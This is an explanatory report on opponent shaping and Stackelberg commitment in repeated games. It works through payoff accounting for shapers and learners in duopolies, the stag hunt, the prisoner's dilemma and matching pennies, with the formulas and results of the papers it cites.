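# When shaping a learner creates surplus and when it transfers it: the role of game structure

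## Shapers, learners and how to count who gains

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's payoff depends on what the others do. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can learn from the results. A learner is a player that changes its strategy in response to the payoffs it has received, moving toward strategies that have done well. Another player that understands how the learner does this can influence what it learns. A shaper is a player that chooses its actions partly for that influence. Opponent shaping is the group of machine-learning methods that train shapers, and despite the name, these methods apply just as well to partners with shared interests. A successful shaper gets a higher payoff than it would have without shaping. The extra may come out of the learner's payoff or from moving both players to an outcome with a larger total.

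Which of these happens depends heavily on the game. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had copies of a small language model play short repeated games, first with two ordinary learners and then with a shaper in place of one. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both do badly if both defect, adding the shaper cut the remaining learner's average payoff from 1.00 to 0.10 per round. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can settle for a hare alone, it raised the learner's payoff from 1.30 to 3.96. The shaper ended on 3.96 in both games, so its score alone doesn't show whether the learner gained or lost.

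### Games, strategies and equilibria

A payoff matrix lists each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Most of the definitions use the small game below, where each cell gives the shaper's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Shaper plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The learner's best response to Up is Left, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and its best response to Down is Right. The shaper's best response is always Up, which gives it one point more than Down whether the learner plays Left or Right. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is playing a best response to the others. This game has exactly one, Up and Left, where the shaper gets 2 and the learner gets 1.

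Up and Left are pure strategies: the player takes one action for certain. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the actions, and the payoffs become averages. Write $x$ for the probability that the shaper plays Down and $y$ for the probability that the learner plays Right. The average payoffs, $V_1$ for the shaper and $V_2$ for the learner, are then

$$V_1 = 2 - x + 2y, \qquad V_2 = 1 - x - y + 2xy.$$

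The shaper does much better in this game if it can commit to a strategy. In a Stackelberg commitment, one player visibly fixes a strategy first, and the other plays a best response to it. If the shaper commits to Down, the learner plays Right, and the shaper gets 3 and the learner 1. If the shaper commits to an even mix of Up and Down, the learner is indifferent between its two actions; if it breaks the tie by playing Right, the shaper averages 3.5 and the learner 0.5. Playing Down slightly more than half the time removes the tie and barely lowers the shaper's average. No other commitment gives the shaper a higher average payoff, so 3.5 is its Stackelberg value, the most the committing player can get when ties are broken in its favour.

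A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. The learner here can guarantee 0.5 by mixing its actions evenly, and the shaper can guarantee 2 by playing Up. Some learners earn less than their security level. In the prisoner's dilemma that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, but their learner ended at 0.10.

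Many games have several equilibria. If one of them gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, it is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium where both players hunt stag, and the difficulty is reaching it.

Repeating a game gives players more strategies, because their actions can now depend on what happened before. In one simple and much-studied class of strategies, they depend only on the previous round. In a game with two actions, such a strategy consists of five probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, belongs to this class. Experiments usually group the rounds into episodes, and a learner typically plays a whole episode with a fixed strategy and revises it before the next. A player can therefore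 use its strategy to reward and punish single moves within an episode. The strategies themselves change more slowly, from one episode to the next, and a shaper tries to steer that change.

### Kinds of learner

How much a shaper can achieve depends on how the learner learns. The simplest type is the naive learner, which treats the other player as fixed and improves only its own payoff against it. In most shaping experiments it does so by gradient ascent: it works out which small change in its strategy would raise its payoff fastest, and takes a step of that kind. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the adjustable parameters of the shaper's and the learner's strategies, and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, a naive learner's update is

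$$\theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2 + \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

If the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the learner's gradient in the small game is $2x - 1$. The learner moves toward Right whenever the shaper plays Down more than half the time, and toward Left otherwise. A shaper who knows this can move the learner in either direction.

Economists and theoretical computer scientists more often define a learner by a guarantee. Regret is the difference between what a player would have earned by playing the best single action in hindsight in every round and what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so in the long run its average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single action. Such a learner cannot stay below its security level for long, since the best single action in hindsight always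 averages at least that much. The guarantee also helps the shaper. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a shaper facing any no-regret learner can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value.

Some no-regret learners are also mean-based, meaning that they rarely play an action whose cumulative payoff is clearly behind another's. In Deng and colleagues' definition, over a run of $T$ rounds, an action that trails another by more than $\gamma T$ is played next with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. With 1,000 rounds and $\gamma$ at 0.05, an action more than 50 points behind has at most a one in twenty chance of being played next. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights, which gives more probability to actions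 with higher past payoffs. Their weakness is that they keep favouring an action with a long record of high payoffs after those payoffs stop, until another action's total overtakes it. A stricter standard, no swap regret, removes this weakness by also requiring that the learner could not have earned more by replacing, say, every Left it played with Right while leaving its other choices alone.

For the purposes of shaping, a network with frozen parameters is still a learner if it adapts to its partner during an episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that read the whole record of an episode against many different fixed strategies. The trained networks identified their opponent and adapted within a single episode of 100 rounds. When the researchers froze one of these networks and trained a new agent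 against it, the new agent learned to exploit the adaptation and took the larger share of the rewards.

### Two ways to build a shaper

The older approach begins from the naive learner's update and puts it inside the shaper's own calculation. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method, LOLA for short. An ordinary learner in the shaper's seat would raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, its payoff against the strategy that the other player has now. A LOLA player raises its payoff against the strategy that the other player will have after one more naive step:

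$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size that the shaper attributes to the learner. The predicted step depends on $\theta_1$, because what the learner finds profitable depends on what the shaper does. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$, and keeping terms up to first order in $\eta$, gives three pieces:

$$\nabla_1 V_1 \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_1)\,\nabla_2 V_2}_{\text{anticipate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2)\,\nabla_2 V_1}_{\text{shape}}$$

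The labels come from Hutter (2021), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. The unlabeled term is the naive gradient. The "anticipate" term corrects it for the learner's next update, which the shaper takes as given and prepares a good reply to. The "shape" term steers that update. Its factor $\nabla_2 V_1$ records which changes in the learner's strategy would help the shaper, and its factor $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$ records how the shaper's strategy alters the direction of the learner's update. Their product points the shaper toward strategies that lead the learner to change in ways that benefit the shaper.

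The small game isolates the "shape" term. The naive gradient for the shaper is $-1$, since Down always lowers its payoff by one point. The "anticipate" term is zero, because that loss is the same whatever the learner does. The "shape" term is $4\eta$, because the shaper's payoff rises at a rate of 2 as the learner moves toward Right, and the learner's incentive to play Right rises at a rate of 2 as the shaper moves toward Down. The full gradient is therefore $4\eta - 1$. A naive shaper moves to Up and stays there. A LOLA shaper with $\eta$ above one quarter moves toward Down until it always plays Down, and by then the learner has switched to Right. The shaper's payoff rises from 2 to 3, while the learner's stays at 1. The shaper's payoff falls at first, because the learner has no reason to move toward Right until $x$ passes one half.

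Foerster and colleagues left the "anticipate" term out of their original rule. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) restored it in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, and also studied a rule they call LookAhead, which keeps the "anticipate" term but drops the "shape" term. A player using LookAhead anticipates the learner's next step without trying to influence it, and mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper also proposes a compromise, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which keeps both terms but scales down the shaping term whenever it would work too strongly against LookAhead's direction or unsettle a resting point of the game.

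LOLA sees one step ahead, and it needs to know the learner's payoffs and learning rule. The later approach gives up the formula and treats a whole run of the learner's updates as one long game. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call this long game a meta-game and their algorithm M-FOS. One move in the meta-game is a full episode of the original game. The state consists of both players' current strategies. The shaper's move is to choose its strategy for the coming episode, its reward is whatever it earns in that episode, and afterwards the learner updates by its own rule and the next move begins. Training maximises the sum of these rewards over the run, which was 100 updates long in their matrix games:

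$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \bar r_t.$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the shaper's return from episode $t$. A general-purpose trial-and-error optimiser does the maximising, so nobody has to write down or differentiate the learner's rule. The rule's effects show up in the shaper's later returns.

A shaper that maximizes its payoff over the whole run can change who benefits. In the small game, it can play Down until the learner has settled on Right, then switch to an even mix of Up and Down. At that mix the naive learner's gradient is zero, so it stays on Right, and the shaper gets 3.5 per round while the learner gets 0.5. LOLA's gradient never leads the shaper to make this switch, because it pushes toward Down at every point. As a result, the shaper gets half a point less per round than it would at the even mix, and the learner gets half a point more.

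M-FOS keeps one policy for playing the game and another for steering the learner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) merges them into SHAPER, a single recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. That memory has to hold both history, the record of moves within the current episode, which a strategy like tit-for-tat needs, and context, the record across episodes, which reveals how the learner is changing. SHAPER keeps its memory through every episode of a trial, and its parameters change only when the trial is over, in the direction that raises total reward for the trial. If the shaper had no memory across episodes, a learner could simply find the best response to it, for example in rock-paper-scissors. Garcia Segura and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by writing a running tally of past outcomes into the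 shaper's prompt.

Weis and colleagues point out a drawback of each approach. Methods that differentiate through the learner's step depend on rigid assumptions about its learning rule, and these become inconsistent when the other player is also a shaper. Methods that lengthen the horizon need a learner that updates often and a shaper that updates rarely. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead have a network discover the update rule. Once in use, the rule takes only the shaper's own experience and payoff matrix as input. Training rewarded it for the agent's payoff over a long series of matches, except in self-play, where the algorithm faces a copy of itself and each copy was credited with the average of the two payoffs. This gave the copies an incentive to raise the total, so self-interest alone may not explain cooperation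 between them.

### The accounting rule

To divide a shaper's gain into its sources, start from a baseline, the payoffs that both players would get without shaping. Let $G$ be the shaper's gain over its baseline payoff, and let $L$ be the learner's loss from its own, counted as zero if the learner gains. Then:

- transferred part $= \min(G, L)$
- created part $= G - \min(G, L)$
- destroyed payoff $= L - G$, when this is positive

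In the small game, the baseline is the Nash equilibrium, where the shaper gets 2 and the learner gets 1. The LOLA player gets 3 and the learner still gets 1, so $G$ is 1, $L$ is 0, and the whole gain is created. The far-sighted shaper gets 3.5 and the learner gets 0.5, so $G$ is 1.5 and $L$ is 0.5, which means 0.5 of the gain is transferred and 1 is created. The total payoff is 4 in both cases, so the extra 0.5 that the far-sighted shaper gets compared with the LOLA player comes entirely from the learner.

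In the prisoner's dilemma result at the beginning, the shaper gains 2.96, of which 0.90 is transferred from the learner and 2.06 is created. In the stag hunt, all of the shaper's gain of 2.66 is created. The learner also gains 2.66, which the rule does not count, so a learner's gain needs to be reported separately. If a shaper gains 1 and the learner loses 3 as a result, the shaper has transferred 1 and destroyed 2.

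When both players lose, there is no gain to divide, and the figure to report is the fall in the total payoff. Letcher and colleagues built a game in which this happens. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and choose how hard to pedal, $x$ and $y$. Each loses $(x+y)^2$ for poor coordination and gains twice its own effort, since pedalling forwards is easier. Two naive learners settle where $x + y = 1$, and their payoffs add up to zero. Two LOLA players each push harder, expecting the other to ease off, but neither does. With $\eta = 0.1$, Hutter's formula for their resting point gives $x + y$ of about 1.31, which makes the total about $-0.82$. Hutter also found that a LOLA player does well against a player using the gentler SOS, so choosing between the algorithms is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

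The rule compares sums, and a sum can rise even when the learner ends up worse off. A Pareto improvement is a stricter standard, because someone must end up better off and nobody in the stated group can end up worse off. A move from payoffs of 2 and 1 to 3 and 1 meets it, but a move to 3.5 and 0.5 does not, although the total is the same. Total payoff here means the sum for the two players, so it leaves out effects on anyone else. For example, two sellers who both gain by learning to charge more have made a Pareto improvement between themselves at their buyers' expense. This report counts outsiders such as these buyers separately and names them.

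Adding payoffs also assumes that a point to one player is worth a point to the other. Foerster and colleagues call the sum of rewards one measure of social welfare, and a stronger claim would be hard to defend. Suppose all the learner's payoffs in the small game are multiplied by ten. Its behaviour need not change, because its best responses stay the same, but the far-sighted shaper's gain of 1.5 is now set against a loss of 5. The shaper then appears to destroy 3.5 of payoff and create none. The Pareto comparison is the same under either scale. Sums are easiest to justify when both players earn money, and hardest when the payoffs are points that a researcher assigned.

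### What the baseline decides

The same final payoffs can count as a transfer, a gain for both players or no change, depending on the baseline they are compared with. In chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran it with payoffs of 3 for going straight against a swerver, 1 for the swerver, 2 each if both swerve, and $-5$ each for a crash. When both players were naive learners, one always ended up yielding, but which one varied from run to run, and both seats averaged 2.00 over ten runs. With a shaper in one seat, the shaper earned 2.98 and the learner 1.01. Relative to the average of 2.00, the shaper gained 0.98 and the learner lost 0.99, which is almost pure transfer. Relative to the runs in which the shaper's seat would have won anyway, shaping changed almost nothing. Relative to the runs in which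 that seat would have yielded, the transfer doubles to 1.98. Relative to a crash, both players gained several points.

Which rounds are counted matters for a similar reason. Lu and colleagues score a shaper on everything it earns while the learner is still changing, whereas Garcia Segura and colleagues scored 100 games that each pair played after training. In the small game, a shaper that plays Down while the learner is still on Left earns 1 per round, half its equilibrium payoff, and a count that begins after training misses this loss. Theorists who study commitment usually compare with a Nash equilibrium of the game played once, and experimenters usually compare with a pair of naive learners. Both baselines are reasonable but can give different results, so the following sections give the baseline for each comparison.

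## Commitment in a duopoly and its effect on leader, follower and total

A duopoly is a market with only two sellers. Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed it in 1934, and it is still the usual example of what is now called Stackelberg commitment. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, responds to it. A leader is the simplest kind of shaper because its strategy stays fixed. A learner that keeps improving its payoff against that strategy ends up choosing what the follower would choose.

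Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. Firm 1 makes $q_1$, firm 2 makes $q_2$, and the market price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$. Each firm's profit is the price times its own output, so firm 2's best response is $q_2 = (1-q_1)/2$, and firm 1's has the same form. If the firms choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for each to make 1/3, which gives a price of 1/3 and a profit of 1/9 each. This baseline is called the Cournot equilibrium.

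Now let firm 1 commit. It knows how firm 2 will respond, so its profit depends only on its own output:

$$q_1\left(1 - q_1 - \tfrac{1-q_1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_1(1-q_1).$$

This is highest at $q_1 = 1/2$. The follower makes 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4.

| | Without commitment | With commitment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 1/9 | 1/8 | +2/144 |
| Follower's profit | 1/9 | 1/16 | −7/144 |
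| Total payoff | 2/9 | 3/16 | −5/144 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2/9 | 9/32 | +8.5/144 |

The leader's whole gain is transferred from the follower, who loses three and a half times what the leader gains. The two firms' combined profit falls by 5/144. Buyers, who are outsiders here, gain the most. Their surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, rises by more than the two firms lose together.

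The leader must be unable to change its output. Once the follower has chosen an output of 1/4, the leader could cut its own to 3/8 and earn 9/64 instead of 8/64. A follower who expects that cut will produce more than 1/4, so an announcement alone achieves nothing.

If the follower has to learn, the leader also loses profit at first. When the leader raises its output to 1/2, the learner is still producing 1/3, so the price falls to 1/6. The leader earns 1/12 in that round, less than its baseline of 1/9, so a firm that looked only one round ahead would not make the move. The leader's profit rises back above 1/9 only once the learner's output drops below 5/18.

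The two firms could earn much more together. If each made 1/4, each would earn 1/8, which is the same for the leader and twice as much for the follower. The leader can't produce this outcome by committing to a fixed quantity, because the follower's best response to 1/4 is 3/8. The outcome requires strategies that reward and punish, and when sellers raise prices together in this way, they gain at their buyers' expense.

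### Prices instead of quantities

The follower's loss depends on what the firms are choosing. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, studied two firms that sell similar but not identical goods and compete on price. Demand for firm $i$'s good is $1 - p_i + a\,p_j$, where $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how much demand firm $i$ gains when firm $j$ raises its price. Without costs, firm $i$'s best response is $(1 + a\,p_j)/2$, so each firm raises its price when the other does.

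With $a = 1/2$ and no costs, their formulas give these results:

| | Both choose at once | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.679 |
| Profit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.460 |

Both firms gain, and the follower gains about eight times as much as the leader. This is a Pareto improvement for the two firms, and the leader's gain is entirely created rather than transferred from the follower. Buyers' surplus, measured from the same demand curves, falls from 0.889 to 0.850, a loss of more than twice the two firms' joint gain.

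Van Damme and Hurkens prove that when the firms are identical, the follower earns more than the leader. If the follower matched the leader's price, the two would earn the same. It undercuts instead because that earns it more, and undercutting takes customers from the leader. The leader still earns more than in the simultaneous game, since it could have committed to that game's equilibrium price but chose a higher one. Van Damme and Hurkens trace the follower's advantage to earlier work, including a 1985 paper by Esther Gal-Or. But Amir and Stepanova show in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that a firm with a large enough cost advantage over its rival does better by moving first.

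The two examples differ in how the follower reacts and in whether it benefits from the leader's move. A quantity leader produces more, which lowers the market price and leads the follower to produce less. A price leader charges more, which sends customers to the follower.

Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that under fairly broad conditions the follower either earns more than the leader or earns less than it would have in the simultaneous game. The game must be symmetric and have a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, and a best-responding player's payoff must move in only one direction as the other player's choice rises. In such a game, a learner facing a committed shaper therefore cannot benefit from the commitment but gain less than the shaper.

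Both firms therefore want the same role, leader in the quantity game and follower in the price game. Van Damme and Hurkens used a measure of how risky it is to wait and concluded that the lower-cost firm will end up leading on price. Total profit is also higher when that firm leads.

### What the leader can count on

Beyond duopolies, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that in a finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same holds for any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random, tells each player only its own part, and neither player can gain by disobeying. In most games the leader's payoff has a single value, but when the follower has ties to break, it can fall anywhere in an interval, and the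 comparison is then between intervals. The result fails with three or more players.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains why the ability to commit doesn't hurt the leader. Suppose the leader commits to its own part of its favourite Nash equilibrium. The follower's strategy in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as before. The leader also does at least as well as in its best correlated equilibrium. That equilibrium solves a maximisation problem with two sets of constraints, one that keeps the follower from disobeying and one that keeps the leader from disobeying. Commitment removes the leader's constraints, which can't lower the maximum.

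The leader must be free to mix here, because committing to a single action can be very bad for it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader that commits to rock loses to paper. Even where committing to a single action works, a mixture may work better, as in the small game with Up and Down, which is Conitzer's example with a point added to each of the leader's payoffs. The follower has to see the mixture but not the action drawn from it. If it saw the draw, the leader could get no more than the 3 it gets by committing to Down. A learner that responds to how often the shaper has played each action is roughly in the follower's position, since it knows the frequencies but has to guess the next move.

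Real commitments are often only partial, and a partial commitment can leave the leader worse off than no commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, constructed a duopoly in which the leader can rule out some quantities in advance but can't fix one. It must promise either to produce between 1/8 and 1/3 or to stay out of that range. If it promises to stay out, both firms may come to expect it to produce 1/8, and no other quantity it is still allowed to produce would earn it more. To avoid that outcome, the leader commits to the range and produces 1/3, although it would have produced 5/11 in the ordinary simultaneous game. With the paper's cost and demand figures, the leader earns 0.081 instead of 0.124, while the follower earns 0.185 instead of 0.124. A leader that is free not to commit at all can always avoid this loss.

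A visible commitment can also reveal information. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), a quantity leader knows something about demand that the follower doesn't. The follower infers demand from the leader's output, so the leader produces less to make demand look weak. The follower usually sees through this, and over a wide range of cases it earns more than the leader.

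### When the follower gains too

Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem covers only the leader's payoff. The follower plays a best response, so its payoff can't fall below its security level, but that level may be far below what it had before. In the small game, the follower's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. In other games, the follower gains a lot. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) gives an example. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

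| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

Top is always better for the leader, so the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, with 3 each. The leader's best commitment is to play Top a third of the time. The follower responds with Right, and the payoffs become 9⅓ and 6⅓. Both players get more than they do at the Nash equilibrium, so all of the leader's gain is new surplus and none of it is transferred from the follower.

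If the leader had committed to Bottom alone, the follower would still have chosen Right, and each would have got 9. When the leader mixes in some Top, it gains a third of a point and the follower loses 2⅔. Comparing the result with the Nash equilibrium hides this loss, because the follower still gets much more than the 3 it got there.

Leonardos and Melolidakis then subtract 8 from the leader's payoffs in the Right column, which leaves 2 and 1 there. Neither player's best responses change, so the Nash equilibrium stays the same. But the leader now gains nothing from commitment, and its best choice is to play Top and get 3. So a shaper can't tell from the players' best responses alone whether it can gain anything. That also depends on how much the follower's choice affects the leader's payoff.

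The most lopsided of their examples is the traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player does best by going one below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. A leader does best by naming 100, 99 and 97 with equal probability. The follower answers with 99, and both average 98⅓. Neither player loses anything, but in Basu's story the money comes from an airline that damaged their luggage.

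In a contest over resources, the follower's result can depend on the leader's budget. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, by Liu, Ni and colleagues, studies two players who divide fixed budgets between battlefields. Each player receives a share of a battlefield's value equal to its share of the resources there. In the paper's worked example, the leader values the two battlefields at 1 and 5, the follower values them at 1 and 0.5, and the follower's budget is 1.

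| Leader's budget | Leader: Nash → commitment | Follower: Nash → commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.161 → 2.458 | 1.223 → 1.079 |
| 2 | 4.889 → 4.915 | 0.611 → 0.657 |

With the large budget, the leader commits even more to the second battlefield than it would in the Nash equilibrium, which leaves more of the first to the follower, who prefers it. With the smaller budget, the leader instead moves resources into the first battlefield. It gains 0.297, of which 0.144 is transferred from the follower and 0.153 is created. At one budget in between, the commitment and Nash outcomes are the same.

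The size of the leader's gain varies just as much. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, optimal commitment earns the leader exactly its equilibrium payoff. In the Blotto game, Liu and colleagues proved that commitment can multiply the leader's payoff by at most the ratio of the combined budgets to the leader's own, which is 1.5 for a leader with twice the follower's budget. For very poor leaders, they found cases where the factor grows without limit.

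### From commitment to learning

All of this assumes a follower that sees the leader's strategy and responds perfectly, whereas a learner sees only what happens to it. Deng and colleagues proved that this difference hardly matters in the long run against a no-regret learner, and the shaper can use the strategy given in their proof.

Let $\alpha$ be the shaper's best commitment, $b$ the response that it wants, and $V$ the Stackelberg value. The learner may be indifferent between $b$ and something else at $\alpha$, and a no-regret learner has no reason to break ties in the shaper's favour. So the shaper gives it a reason. Deng and colleagues assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no combination of its other actions does at least as well against everything. It follows that there is some strategy $\alpha'$ against which $b$ beats every alternative by at least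 some margin $\kappa$. The shaper plays

$$\alpha^* = (1-\delta)\,\alpha + \delta\,\alpha'$$

in every round, with a small $\delta$. Now $b$ is the learner's only best response, and each round in which it plays anything else costs it at least $\delta\kappa$. If its total regret after $T$ rounds is $R_T$, it can have done this in at most $R_T/(\delta\kappa)$ rounds. Since $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, these rounds become a vanishing share of the run. In the rest the shaper gets $V$ minus a small amount proportional to $\delta$, and it can make that amount as small as it likes.

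In the small game, where the Stackelberg value is 3.5, suppose the shaper plays Down 53 percent of the time. Right then earns the learner 0.06 more per round than Left. If the learner's regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it has played Left at most 16,667 times, and the shaper has averaged at least 3.43. Playing Down only 51 percent of the time aims for a higher payoff, but it reduces the learner's incentive to 0.02, so the learner can play Left three times as often and the shaper's guaranteed average drops to 3.39. A smaller $\delta$ needs a longer run to give the shaper a higher guaranteed average.

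In the quantity duopoly the shaper doesn't need this trick, because the learner's only best response to 1/2 is already 1/4. The shaper can produce 1/2 in every round and wait for the learner to respond with 1/4.

Deng and colleagues also found that the shaper's long-run average payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the learner has no swap regret. The same is true if a no-regret learner has only two actions, because it then has no swap regret either. If the actions are Left and Right, the only possible swaps are to replace every Left with Right, replace every Right with Left, or do both. The regret from doing both is the sum of the other two regrets, which the no-regret guarantee already keeps small. With three or more actions, a shaper can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner.

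### The most a no-regret learner can lose

A no-regret learner can't stay below its security level for long, and this limits what a shaper can take. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the frequencies with which the shaper has used its actions over $T$ rounds, and let $s$ be the learner's security level. The learner's average payoff is then at least

$$\max_b u(\bar\alpha, b) - \frac{R_T}{T} \;\ge\; s - \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

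The inequality holds because, against fixed frequencies, the best single action does at least as well as any mixture, including the one that secures $s$. Over a long run, the learner therefore loses at most $B - s$ relative to a baseline $B$. The shaper's gain can include at most that much transferred surplus, so the rest must be created.

In the duopoly, the follower's security level is zero, because a rival that produces 1 or more drives the price to zero. The follower loses 7/144, and the most it could lose is 1/9, or 16/144. A shaper that pushed the follower's profit to zero would earn nothing itself.

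The next table gives the limit for four games that appear often in shaping experiments. The baseline is the Nash equilibrium for matching pennies, where one player wins a point by matching the other's coin and loses a point otherwise. For the other three games, the baseline is what Garcia Segura and colleagues measured for two naive learners.

| Game | Baseline | Security level | Largest long-run loss |
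|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

These limits depend on the baseline. If two stag hunters already get 4 each, either can lose up to 3, but a driver in chicken who would have yielded anyway has nothing to lose.

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is only partly reassuring. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a learner with no regret over single moves must defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. That protects it from exploitation, but it also rules out lasting cooperation and keeps the shaper's payoff at 1 as well. A learner that chooses between strategies for a whole episode does not have to defect, because cooperating may be its best strategy in hindsight against a shaper that rewards cooperation.

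The learners in most shaping experiments don't have the guarantee. Gradient ascent can provide it when a player adjusts its probabilities directly and shrinks its steps at the right rate. But experimenters usually train neural networks or strategies with memory, where small improvements can leave the learner stuck at a poor strategy, and they stop after a limited number of updates. Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner, for example, ended the prisoner's dilemma far below its security level. In chicken, it lost almost exactly as much as the limit allows, but there it could secure a payoff of 1 just by yielding every time.

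## Matching pennies, where every gain is the learner's loss

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The shaper wins a point from the learner if the sides match and loses one to the learner if they differ.

| | Learner shows heads | Learner shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Shaper shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. The baseline is the Nash equilibrium, in which both players play heads and tails with equal probability and average zero. Since the total can't change, the shaper's gain over the baseline, $G$, equals the learner's loss, $L$. Shaping therefore transfers payoff without creating or destroying any. The same reasoning applies to any constant-sum game, where the payoffs add up to a fixed number that need not be zero.

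### Why commitment adds nothing

If the shaper commits to heads with probability $p$, the learner's best response is to show the side that the shaper shows less often. The shaper's average payoff is then $-|2p-1|$, which reaches its maximum of zero at $p = 1/2$. This is the shaper's equilibrium strategy, so committing earns it no more than the equilibrium payoff.

The same is true of every constant-sum game. A follower that maximises its own payoff also minimises the leader's, so a leader can get no more than its security level. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 adds that going first costs the leader nothing either. Write $u_1(x,y)$ for the shaper's average payoff when it uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the learner uses $y$. Then

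$$\max_x \min_y u_1(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u_1(x,y).$$

By the minimax theorem, if both players play optimally, the shaper gets the same expected payoff whether it or the learner commits to a strategy first. This payoff is the value of the game, and the shaper gets it in every Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds only if both players can use mixed strategies.

### The long-run limit against a no-regret learner

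Deng and colleagues proved that in a constant-sum game, a shaper can't average more than the game's value in the long run against a no-regret learner. The proof starts from the fact that the learner's average payoff is at least $\max_b u_2(\bar\alpha, b) - R_T/T$, where $\bar\alpha$ is again the shaper's action frequencies over $T$ rounds and $R_T$ is the learner's regret.

The learner's best action against $\bar\alpha$ is also the worst one for the shaper, because the two payoffs have a fixed sum. Subtracting the learner's average from that sum gives a ceiling on the shaper's average:

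$$\min_b u_1(\bar\alpha, b) + \frac{R_T}{T} \;\le\; V + \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The last step holds because the value $V$ is the most any mixture can guarantee. As $T$ grows, $R_T/T$ shrinks to zero, and the ceiling falls to $V$. The proof covers shapers that react to the learner's moves, and learners with any number of actions.

The ceiling applies to the average. A learner with a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds may have lost only 0.001 points per round, but 1,000 points in total.

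### What a shaper can take in a finite game

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows how a shaper can collect such points in matching pennies. The learner uses Multiplicative Weights. For each action, it keeps a running total $h$ of what that action would have earned, and it plays the action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta h}$, where $\eta$ is its step size.

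The shaper shows tails in odd rounds and heads in even rounds. In the first round the learner mixes evenly, so the shaper averages zero. Heads would have won that round for the learner, so its totals are now 1 for heads and $-1$ for tails, and it leans toward heads. The shaper shows heads and averages

$$\frac{e^{\eta} - e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta}} = \tanh \eta.$$

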